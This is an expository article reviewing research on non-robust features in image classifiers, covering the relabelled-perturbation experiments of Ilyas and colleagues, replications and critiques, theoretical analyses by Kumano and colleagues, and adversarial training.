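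### The definition of a non-robust feature

The definition covers two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a single number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With E for the average over the data:

- f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.
- f is γ-robustly useful if E[ minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all δ within the budget ] ≥ γ.
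- f is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

A non-robust feature therefore agrees with the label on clean data, and an attacker can make it disagree on average. In the toy problem, with its budget of 0.4, the values are:

| Feature | Usefulness on clean data | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.20 | −0.20 |
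| Sum of the hundred weak features | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Sign of the strong feature | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Ordinary training rewards only the middle column, so it favours the sum.

### Two ways to choose the target

Ilyas and colleagues built their training sets as follows:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on clean images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image, either at random from all the classes or as the next class in numerical order.
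3. Perturb the image towards t with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3 on restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal photographs into nine classes.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
5. Train a new network on the stored images only, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

The CIFAR-10 budget is small. Spread evenly over the image, it comes to about 2.3/255 per pixel value.

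With random targets, about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its true label, because the draw includes the true class. The visible object still doesn't predict the label, since a picture of a dog is equally likely to carry any of the ten labels. With shifted targets, the visible object perfectly predicts the assigned label, which is always wrong. Every dog is labelled "frog", for example, so a new network that learned from the visible objects would call clean dogs frogs.

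| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on restricted ImageNet.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), by the same group, explains why the result is informative. Suppose the source network had given a large weight to a pattern that has nothing to do with the class in natural images. An attacker could exploit that weight, and a new network could learn the pattern from the relabelled set. But the pattern would be useless on clean test images, so the new network would do no better than chance on them.

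Ilyas and colleagues searched over learning rates and other training settings, which could tune a network to the test set. They therefore also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected. The networks scored 55% with random targets and 44% with shifted ones, so tuning can't explain much of the result.

### Replications

The effect has held up well, although its size varies. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, two initially sceptical researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reimplemented the experiment and got it to work. These are clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 from several groups, including a replication from 2026 by Crawford and colleagues. One row comes from *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), which used the experiment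 as a baseline:

| Study | Random targets | Targets from a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Springer and colleagues | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* | 64.3% | not tested |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | not tested | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | not tested | 23.7% |

Every figure is well above 10%, but with a fixed rule the best result is twice the worst. The usually quoted figure, 43.7%, is the highest of the five.

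The effect also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, tested five collections, using random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24%, compared with 88.55% for a network trained normally and 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, such a network reached 81.62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Attacks at 4/255 reduced the accuracy of these networks to almost zero, and ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise reduced most of them to only slightly above chance.

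### The toy problem with the labels flipped

In the toy problem there are only two classes, so the shifted target is always t = −y. The attack moves the mean of each weak feature from 0.2y to −0.2y, which is the same as 0.2t. Measured against the new label, the weak features look exactly as they do in clean data. The strong feature keeps its sign, so it now agrees with the label only 10% of the time. The best classifier for the relabelled set answers with the sign of

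S − 5.5 · sign(s).

On clean data, S has mean 20y. The strong feature is right 90% of the time, and in those cases it pushes the rule toward the wrong answer. This reduces the margin to 14.5, and the rule is correct 92.7% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, the margin is 25.5 and the rule is correct 99.5% of the time. Clean accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 92.7% + 0.1 × 99.5% ≈ 93.3%.

Training on the same images with their true labels gave 6.7%. The two figures add up to 100% because the training sets contain identical images with the two class names swapped, which makes the classifiers give opposite answers to every image.

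The symmetry also gives the results for smaller budgets. With a budget of 0.3, the true labels gave a clean accuracy of 16.6%, so the flipped labels give 83.4%. At 0.2, the attack only cancels the weak features, so a classifier trained with flipped labels can learn only from a strong feature that predicts the wrong class, and its clean accuracy is 10%.

### Why ten classes are less tidy

Ilyas and colleagues' network trained with shifted targets assigned 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images to their true class and 16.2% to the next class, which was the label that images of the same kind of object had in training. It assigned the other 40.1% to the remaining eight of the ten classes.

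Nakkiran pointed out that putting the true labels back on the training images would move every answer down by one class, which would make the 16.2% correct. Training on these images with true labels should therefore give a clean accuracy of about 16%, and the two accuracies add up to only about 60%.

In Nakkiran's replication, the network for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 assigned 40.4% of clean images to the next class. By the same reasoning, training on his training images with their true labels should give about 40% accuracy on clean images. Fowl and colleagues measured 7.25% with a targeted attack at that budget. They ran 250 steps of PGD and Nakkiran ran ten, which probably explains much of the gap, since they also found that weaker attacks reduce accuracy less.

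None of this applies when the target classes are chosen at random. Two pictures of dogs may then be labelled "ship" and "cat", and no renaming of the classes can turn both labels back into "dog".

### Faint robust cues

A perturbation towards "cat" might also make the picture slightly more like a cat in ways a person could recognise. A new network could then learn from these robust features. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage*.

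Engstrom and colleagues give a simple example of how it can happen. Let a feature f be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let the attacker change it by at most 0.1. The feature is clearly robust. Write the target as t = 1 for cat and t = −1 for dog. The attack changes f to f + 0.1t, and the average of t · f goes:

- from 0 to 0.1 with random targets
- from −1 to −0.9 with shifted targets.

With random targets, a linear classifier would learn a small positive weight for f. That weight hardly helps on the training set, where f has the wrong sign for half the images. But on clean images nothing competes with it, so even a tiny positive weight classifies every cat and dog correctly. With shifted targets, the weight would be negative and the classifier would misclassify every clean image.

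Goh looked for the effect in CIFAR-10 using ten features from a robust linear classifier, one per class. Because the features are linear, he could verify their robustness by calculation rather than by an attack. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets, using only these ten features. Its accuracy on clean test images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with shifted ones.

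So some of the accuracy from random targets can come from robust features. Goh's ten features reach 23.5% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the full CIFAR-10 result. Goh himself compares 23.5% with 88%, but 88% appears to be the restricted ImageNet result. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, the ten features account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. He calls his estimate a weak lower bound because features from a robust deep network might recover more.

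Goh checked that his features withstand changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.25, but the perturbations in the relabelled sets had a length of up to 0.5, which might have been enough to reverse the features. In that case, the features should have done better than chance with shifted targets, but they did worse than chance.

A control by Ilyas and colleagues also supports this. When they computed the perturbations from a robust source network, random targets gave 25.2% accuracy on clean images and shifted targets gave 5.8%. The network trained on shifted targets assigned 65.5% of clean images to the next class, so it had mostly learned from the visible objects.

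*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* repeats Goh's test with features from robust deep networks, but for universal perturbations, each of which has to work on many images. A new network trained from scratch on relabelled images with these perturbations, from ten groups of ImageNet classes, reached only 26.5% accuracy on clean images. A linear classifier restricted to robust features reached 22.3%, while one using features from a separately trained standard network reached 35.0%. Robust features might therefore explain much of a result as weak as 26.5%. Ordinary perturbations gave 78.7% on the same data, but the paper does not repeat Goh's test for them.

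Engstrom and colleagues accept Goh's point about random targets but reply that they designed the shifted set partly to address it, because any robust cue that survives in that set points to the wrong class. Goh agrees that his test found no leakage there. Studies that use only random targets, such as Mouton and colleagues' medical experiments, lack this protection, so robust cues may explain part of the accuracy they report.

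### Learning from wrong labels without any perturbation

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations matter. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then ran it on the 50,000 training images, kept only the 18,768 it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions, leaving the pixels unchanged. A new ResNet-18 trained on only these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

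In his other experiment, he trained a small network on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it reached 99.1% accuracy, and then ran it on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST. He labelled each picture with the digit the network predicted, so a dress might be labelled an 8, and trained a new network on these labelled pictures. Although it was trained only on clothing pictures, the new network classified 91.04% of MNIST's test digits correctly. Scaling the clothing pictures to MNIST's average brightness and contrast raised this to 94.5%.

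Wallace explains Ilyas and colleagues' result as distillation, which means training one network on another network's answers. A trained network's mistakes reflect what it has learned, so a new network that fits enough of them will partly reconstruct the original. On this view, the result is a special case in which the mistakes come from an attack.

He also gives a small example with no real pattern to learn. He scattered 32 points at random over a square, gave each a random label, and trained a network until it fitted all of them. He then trained a second network only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, and it classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly. Guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time. This was a single run, and the test points were the ones the first network had memorised, but it suggests that training on a relabelled set can transfer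 a decision boundary that reflects no general pattern.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network can't be copying the source network's parameters, because the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. They argue that the new network must be learning features from the source, as they originally claimed. For example, a moderately good source network may have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, and so label a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on the mislabelled horse learns the same association, which helps on the test set because frogs tend to appear on green backgrounds.

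The reply seems right that success on clean test images still needs explaining. Distillation explains how information about the source network gets into the training set, but not why that information is useful on clean images that neither network has seen. For that, the source's patterns must also hold in the data. The random points can't show this kind of success because they have no test set.

Engstrom and colleagues also point to Nakkiran's perturbations, which fool one network but not others. These images match the source network's predictions as well as ordinary adversarial images do, so pure distillation should work equally well on them. With shifted targets, however, the new networks classified only 2.5% and 2.8% of clean images correctly under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, respectively, and assigned 75.9% and 70.8% to the next class.

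That evidence is incomplete because the visible objects also predict the shifted label, so the new networks may have learned from the objects simply because this was easier. Crawford and colleagues' version with random targets removes most of this problem. The objects there don't help predict the label, and the new network still reached only 11.3%. A training set that agrees with the source network's answers is therefore not enough to teach a new network something useful, though some perturbations do.

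Wallace's experiments show that good accuracy after training on labels that look wrong is not by itself evidence of non-robust features, because the useful feature may be a robust one, such as a green background. The evidence for non-robust features comes from the design of the shifted set, where only a small perturbation connects an image to its new label in a way that helps on clean data.

### What the shifted labels rule out

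The visible objects in the shifted set point to the wrong class, so neither they nor faint traces of robust features can explain an accuracy of 43.7%, or even the 21.9% in the weakest replication. The perturbations must have reversed some patterns that predict the class in clean images.

The shifted labels also answer an objection to the formal definition. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce something that counts as useful and non-robust. Take the toy problem's strong feature and add a hundred pixels of pure noise, each with standard deviation 1. Let h be the sum of the noise pixels divided by 10, and define

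f = (sign(s) + h) / √2.

The feature f has a usefulness of 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. The attacker can shift h by 4, which lowers the usefulness to (0.8 − 4)/√2 ≈ −2.26. So f meets the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although everything useful in it is robust. Nakkiran goes further, calling the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

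Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such cases but argue that the experiment excludes them. An attack on f changes only the noise. If the attacked examples are relabelled −y, a classifier trained on them learns to rely on the noise and to associate the strong feature with the wrong label. On clean data the noise does not predict the label, and the classifier is right only about 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Features of this kind could not have produced accuracies far above chance on CIFAR-10. Goh agrees that the experiment makes this distinction, but says that nobody yet has a short definition that does.

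The result is weaker evidence about what networks prefer to learn, because the preference evidently depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues' network chose the true class more often than the next class, by 43.7% to 16.2%, and Engstrom and colleagues take this as a measure of its preference for non-robust features over robust ones. In Nakkiran's replication, the margin was much smaller with an ℓ2 budget, at 33.2% to 27.3%, and with an ℓ∞ budget the network chose the next class more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%.

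Neither accuracy measures how much a normally trained network gains from non-robust features. Robust features lower the accuracy for shifted targets, and leakage may raise it for random targets.

The reversed patterns may also have more to do with visible objects than the experiment suggests. Springer and colleagues regard many non-robust features as small parts of larger patterns. They tested networks trained on shifted sets, using images they had built to carry only a robust network's features. If non-robust features were separate from robust ones, these networks should have scored below chance. They scored 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above chance, but 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, about twice the chance rate. However, Crawford and colleagues found that images built this way still contain some non-robust features, which is a reason for caution.

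Usefulness may also be limited to one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried methods that learn from images without labels, such as contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar responses to altered copies of the same picture. They built their own training images rather than using the relabelled sets. For Tiny-ImageNet, they started with random noise and altered it until a standard network's second-to-last layer responded as it would to a natural image. Ordinary training with labels on these images gave 64.5% of the accuracy achieved with natural images, compared with 7.4% for contrastive learning and 14.1% for a diffusion model. For images built from a robust network, the figures were 88.0%, 77.5% and 86.1%.

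Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training rather than really useful. This may go too far, because pictures built from noise are a hard test. When Ilyas and colleagues built such pictures with a standard CIFAR-10 network, even ordinary training with labels reached only 45.60% accuracy, compared with 87.68% when they started from other photographs. They suggest that the pictures built from noise may be too unlike natural ones. Li and colleagues' finding still limits the claim that non-robust features are useful. The shifted-label experiment shows that these features help networks that learn from labels, but not whether they would help a network that learns in another way.

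## Which perturbations a new network can learn from, and why

A new network can learn to classify clean images from ordinary relabelled perturbations, but not from perturbations that don't transfer between networks. If the network is simple enough, one can calculate what it learns from a perturbation.

### One hidden layer and images at right angles

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) does this for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The network has one hidden layer of leaky ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Only the hidden layer is trained, in infinitely small steps for an unlimited time.

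They assume that the N training images are nearly at right angles to one another, so that xₙ · xₖ is close to zero for every pair. Frei and colleagues had proved in 2023 that such a network ends up giving the same answers as a linear rule:

F(z) = Σ λₙyₙ(xₙ · z) = w · z, where w = Σ λₙyₙxₙ.

Each training image pushes the prediction toward its own label, in proportion to its similarity to the new image z. The weights λₙ are all positive and lie between fixed limits, so no single image dominates.

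The gradient of a linear rule is the same everywhere. The best perturbation of ℓ2 length ε towards target tₙ is therefore

δₙ = ε · tₙ · w / ‖w‖.

This perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images. It can look like noise because it adds up many unrelated pictures. Its direction is the same for every image, and only its sign depends on the target.

Now train a new network on the pairs (xₙ + δₙ, tₙ). If the perturbed images are still nearly at right angles, the theorem applies again, with new weights μₙ:

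G(z) = Σ μₙtₙ(xₙ · z) + Σ μₙtₙ(δₙ · z).

Each δₙ contains a factor tₙ, and tₙ · tₙ = 1, so the labels drop out of the second sum. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives

G(z) / Σμₙ = Σ μₙtₙ(xₙ · z) / Σμₙ + ε · F(z) / ‖w‖.

The first term is what the network learns from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second always has the same sign as the original rule, so the new network gives the same answer as the old one wherever the second term is larger.

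### Random labels and flipped labels

If the targets are random, the votes in the first term mostly cancel, while the second term doesn't depend on the labels at all. Suppose there are a million training images with a million pixel values each, all exactly at right angles, of length 1,000 and with equal weights. Let ε be 0.005, which is small enough for the theorem when γ = 0.9. Take a test image of class y that is slightly similar to every training image of its class and equally dissimilar to every image of the other, with products of 1,000 and −1,000. (The product of a training image with itself is 1,000,000.)

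| Training labels | Test image | Visible-image term | Perturbation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Slightly similar to its whole class | typically about 1, either sign | 5y |
| Random | Copy of training image 1 | t₁ | 0.005y₁ |
| Flipped (t = −y) | Slightly similar to its whole class | −1,000y | 5y |

In the first row, the new network almost always gives the same answer as the original rule. In the second row, a single vote with a random label decides the answer.

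Kumano and colleagues prove the general version for random labels. As the numbers of images and pixel values grow, the two networks agree with a probability of at least 99.99%, except on inputs that are very similar to a few training images and not even weakly similar to many others. These exceptions include a training image itself and the sum of three training images. The proof also assumes that the original votes on z don't largely cancel. Test sets rarely contain near-copies of training images, so the exceptions should reduce accuracy only slightly.

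The third row is a problem for the theory because flipped labels are the two-class counterpart of the shifted labels in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. With equal weights, the perturbation term dominates only if ε exceeds the length of the average of all the yₙxₙ, which is 1 in this example. The toy problem has a similar threshold, where the budget equals the weak features' mean. The theorem's conditions keep ε below the length of the average, so it explains learning from random labels but not from flipped ones. Kumano and colleagues treat flipped labels separately, with the added assumption that standard networks rely mainly on non-robust features. This assumption has some experimental support.

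The theorem's assumption that training images are nearly at right angles to each other is also unrealistic. Vectors as close to right angles as the theorem requires can't outnumber their dimensions, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with only 3,072 pixel values each.

### Perturbations added to noise

Kumano and colleagues also add the perturbations to random noise instead of natural images. This rules out accidental clues, such as a real horse in the background of a frog picture labelled "horse".

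The algebra is the same, but the visible-image term now compares z with noise unrelated to any class. The average of many such comparisons is close to zero, so the theorem is stronger. For any input z, the two networks agree with a probability of at least 99.99% if both numbers are large, there are at least as many noise images as original ones, and the number of pixel values exceeds the square of the number of noise images. The new network can then classify all the original training images correctly without having seen a natural image.

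In a test with artificial data, a network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images reached 63% accuracy on the original data when each image had 100 pixel values, and 99% when each had 10,000. Training on noise without perturbations gave about 50%. At 10,000 pixel values, the theorem covers fewer than 100 noise images, so the effect also occurs well outside the conditions of the proof.

The original data in this test were random noise with random labels, so there was no class pattern to find. The second network still recovered the labels that the first had memorised. The perturbations pass on the first network's rule, even if that rule does not work on new images. It works on them only if the training images contain patterns that hold generally. The theorem therefore fits Wallace's account of the relabelled experiment as distillation at least as well as it fits the account based on features.

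Perturbations can be easy to learn without being informative. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* proves that a linear classifier can separate one-step perturbations by label, even when they come from a two-layer network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the classes. So the fact that a new network can fit a set of perturbations is not evidence that they will help on clean images.

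With deeper networks and real images, Kumano and colleagues got these clean accuracies using ℓ2 perturbations. Their random labels always differ from the true one:

| Data | Natural images, random wrong label | Natural images, next class | Noise images, random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

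Random labels work better than shifted ones on all three, as one might expect from the two-term formula. An ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 gave 51.5% accuracy with shifted labels, higher than Ilyas and colleagues' 43.7%. Even perturbations confined to a few pixels gave 54.9% on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

A CIFAR-10 network learned nothing from the noise images. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise and photographs may be too different for anything learned from one to apply to the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ilyas and colleagues reached 45.6% accuracy with pictures built from noise. But they used a different procedure, which took 10,000 steps and matched the response of an entire layer instead of aiming for a class.

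### Wide networks

A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024), drops most of these assumptions. "Two-layer" means the same design as before, with one hidden layer and an output layer.

| | First paper | Wide-network paper |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly at right angles | Any |
| Perturbation | Computed from the linear rule | One gradient step on the network itself |
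| Budget | Very small | Any |
| Training time | Infinite | Any |
| Loss | Exponential or logistic | Any differentiable loss that never falls as the error grows |
| Neurons | Leaky ReLU, no bias terms | ReLU or leaky ReLU, bias terms allowed |
| Width of the hidden layer | Any | Very large, but finite |
| Classes | Two | Two |
| Hidden layers | One | One |

The proof uses the fact that training barely changes each neuron in a very wide network, because so many neurons share the work. Almost every neuron that responds to an image before training still responds to it afterwards, which makes the network's behaviour nearly linear in its parameters. The perturbation for image xₙ then points along

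Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ + a remainder.

For plain ReLU neurons, Φ(xₙ, xₖ) is the probability that a random neuron responds to both images. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, but images similar to xₙ now get more weight, so different images get different perturbations. The remainder matters less as the number of pixel values or the training time increases.

The greater generality has a price. In the first paper, the perturbation term automatically had the sign of the original rule. In the second, agreement between two such expressions is one of the theorem's conditions:

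original: Σ yₖ Φ(xₖ, z)(xₖ · z)

learned from perturbations alone: Σₙ Φ(δₙ, z) Σₖ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ)(xₖ · z).

If Φ were constant, both expressions would have the sign of Σ yₖ(xₖ · z), so their signs would always agree. Because Φ varies, their signs can differ unless z is similar to all the images of one class and dissimilar to all those of the other. The theorem also requires both expressions to be far enough from zero. More pixel values always help meet this requirement, while a larger budget, more images or longer training help only up to a point.

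The required width grows at least as fast as the square of the number of pixel values, so it would be in the millions for CIFAR-10. But in Kumano and colleagues' experiments with artificial data, about 100 neurons were enough.

The restriction to one hidden layer probably matters more. The features in this theory are pixel-by-pixel sums of the training images. A deep network responds to textures, parts and shapes, and the theory doesn't cover perturbations that exploit those.

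### Learning and transfer go together

The two-term formula applies to a new network built like the source. A network with a different architecture may not respond to everything in the perturbation. In the toy problem, for example, network A adds up weak features 1 to 60 and network B adds up weak features 41 to 100. An attack on A makes A wrong on 93.9% of examples and B wrong on 30.3%.

We relabel the attacked examples with t = −y and train new networks on them. A network that takes features 1 to 60 as input learns to add them all, because they all correlate positively with t, and it classifies 93.9% of clean examples correctly. A network that takes features 41 to 100 learns to add the 20 that correlate positively with t and subtract the 40 that correlate negatively. On clean data, the result has mean 4y − 8y = −4y, which gives an accuracy of 30.3%.

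In both cases, clean accuracy after training equals the error rate under the transferred attack, because both measures depend on the same comparison between the features' means before and after the attack. The attack fools a network when it reverses the features that network uses, and a new network of the same kind can learn those reversed features from the relabelled set.

Ilyas and colleagues found this relationship in real networks. They trained five architectures on the shifted-label CIFAR-10 set made with a ResNet-50. They also trained a standard network of each architecture and measured how often perturbations from the ResNet-50 fooled it. The architectures that reached higher clean accuracy after training on the relabelled set were also fooled more often. At Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting only images that the network assigned to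 the target class, and found the same pattern.

Five architectures and one source network are not many, and the comparison doesn't show what causes the pattern. Nakkiran's experiment is a useful complement, because he kept the architecture the same and changed the perturbations instead. He used shifted labels, with ordinary PGD and with his own non-transferring attack. The table puts his transfer rates next to the answers that new networks gave on clean images after training:

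| Perturbations | Transfer to the target class | Answer is the true class | Answer is the next class | Average for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% | 2.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% | 3.3% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% | 4.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% | 4.9% |

Clean accuracy rises with the transfer rate in every row. In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues said his non-transferring set fits the trend line from their five architectures.

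### Accuracy below chance

An accuracy of 2.5% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. The fourth column shows that the network learned from the visible objects, which are labeled as the next class in a shifted set.

The same thing happens in the toy problem. The attack on A does not change features 61 to 100, which all point away from the new label. A network given only these features learns to subtract them and gets 10.3% accuracy on clean data, where guessing would give 50%.

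To judge whether a network trained with shifted labels has learned anything from the perturbations, therefore, we should compare how often it picks the true class with the average for the eight other classes that the visible objects don't suggest, not with 10%. With Nakkiran's attacks, the network picks the true class slightly less often than that average, so there is no sign that the perturbations taught it anything useful. With ordinary PGD, it picks the true class five to seven times as often as the average.

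The baseline also matters when interpreting weak results. Kumano and colleagues' sparse perturbations gave only 0.71% accuracy on MNIST with shifted labels, compared with 28.4% with random labels. The perturbations evidently contained something useful, but the network relied on the digits themselves when these predicted the label.

With random labels, 10% is again the right baseline. Crawford and colleagues tested non-transferring perturbations both ways:

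| CIFAR-10 training set | Random labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Non-transferring perturbations | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Only the 7.8% figure is below chance. It is still well above Nakkiran's 2.5%, perhaps because some useful patterns remained in the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues warn that such patterns are hard to remove completely.

The 11.3% figure is also more informative because Nakkiran's perturbations may contain evidence for the true class y as well. In a shifted set, that evidence always appears with the next class's label, so the new network learns the same wrong association from it as from the visible objects. With random labels, it appears with every label equally often, so the network learns nothing from it. Part of the drop from 33.4% to 7.8% may therefore come from this mislabeled evidence, while the drop from 62.0% to 11.3% mostly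 reflects the loss of useful evidence for the right label.

### Are they features if other methods can't learn them?

All these networks learned from labels. Li and colleagues object that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They compare a pattern that helps only label-trained networks to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class.

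They tested four ways of learning:

- ordinary training with labels
- contrastive learning
- masked image modelling, which hides parts of a picture and trains a network to fill them in
- diffusion, which trains a network to remove noise.

Li and colleagues built the training images from the features of either a standard or a robust network. After training, they froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its internal features, using the same images and labels. They then divided the classifier's accuracy on clean test images by the accuracy the same method reached with natural training images.

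On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 30.7% for non-robust features and 79.1% for robust ones. Contrastive learning had a ratio of 43.3% with non-robust features. In another of their tests, a contrastive network trained on natural images had an accuracy of 78.5%, so 43.3% would correspond to roughly 34%, more than three times the rate of guessing. "Largely useless" is too strong for that result, though it does describe the 7.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. (Li and colleagues' table lists 13.4% as the lowest ratio on Tiny-ImageNet, which doesn't fit with the 7.4%.)

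They also built pictures from networks that had learned without labels. These are clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, for pictures that started as noise:

| Source of the features | Labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

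Each method's features are most useful to that method, although the masked-image network's features help contrastive learning almost as much. Training with labels also gets little from the other methods' features.

Transfer follows the same pattern. Perturbations transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. These results depend partly on the details of the attack. Perturbations against the contrastive training objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler attack, which pushed the network's response away from its response to the clean image, reduced it to 33.2%.

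A weakness in the main test could account for part of the result. According to Li and colleagues' appendix, the non-robust pictures could differ from their starting images by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, while the robust ones could change without limit. A non-robust picture that starts as a photograph therefore still shows the original, unrelated object, and its label depends on a very faint pattern. Training with labels rewards a network for finding that pattern. The pattern is of little use to a network learning to fill in missing patches, so that network may discard it, leaving the linear classifier unable to use it.

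The starting images also affect how hard the test is. One of the paper's figures shows Tiny-ImageNet pictures built from noise, but the appendix lists only photographs as starting images for that dataset. If the appendix is right, the difficulty of learning from noise can't explain the low numbers on Tiny-ImageNet.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust pictures are not very robust, and concluded that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues saw the same gap but explain it differently. Under attacks of size 8/255, such a network kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Over 90% of the successful attacks also noticeably changed the output of separately trained copies, so they mostly exploited shared features rather than one network's peculiarities. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robust pictures still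 contain non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up again. Their explanation doesn't address whether non-robust features are useful without labels.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes a feature useful. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, regardless of the learning method. Li and colleagues call it truly useful only if several learning methods can build good internal features from it. A slight tint that predicted the class well would meet the first definition but might not meet the second. Contrastive learning, for instance, would tend to miss the tint because it usually includes random colour changes and teaches the network to ignore them.

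The comparison with backdoors is imperfect because the patterns that networks learn from relabelled PGD images help them classify clean test images, which contain no backdoor mark. Li and colleagues show that such patterns can be of little use to a network that learns without labels, and that perturbations based on them may not fool it.

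## Training on adversarial images recomputed at every step

All the training sets described so far were fixed before training began. Adversarial training instead computes new perturbations at every step, using the network being trained. The images keep their true labels, as they did in the fixed sets that cut accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to about 7%, but adversarially trained networks usually classify 80% to 95% of those clean images correctly.

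### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues frame training as a min-max problem. They look for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss when each image is replaced by the point within the perturbation budget around it where the loss is highest.

On CIFAR-10 their training program repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images with their true labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
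3. Attack the network in its current state with 7 steps of PGD, each of size 2/255.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels, and change θ slightly to lower it.
5. Discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

One random start per image is enough, because the same image gets a new start in the next pass through the data.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses. If δ* is the perturbation that maximises the loss, stepping down the gradient ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y) also lowers that maximum loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLU neurons aren't smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily.

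The objective also protects clean accuracy to some extent, because the unmodified image (δ = 0) is within the budget and its loss therefore can't exceed the maximum. This only helps if the attack in step 3 comes close to that maximum, which one-step attacks sometimes fail to do.

### Why the network does not learn the features backwards

In the toy problem, each weak feature has mean 0.2y and the attacker can shift it by 0.4. Suppose a classifier gives one weak feature the weight w. The table shows how much the feature contributes to the right answer on average:

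| Weight w | Clean data | Fixed set, true labels | Attack recomputed for this w |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

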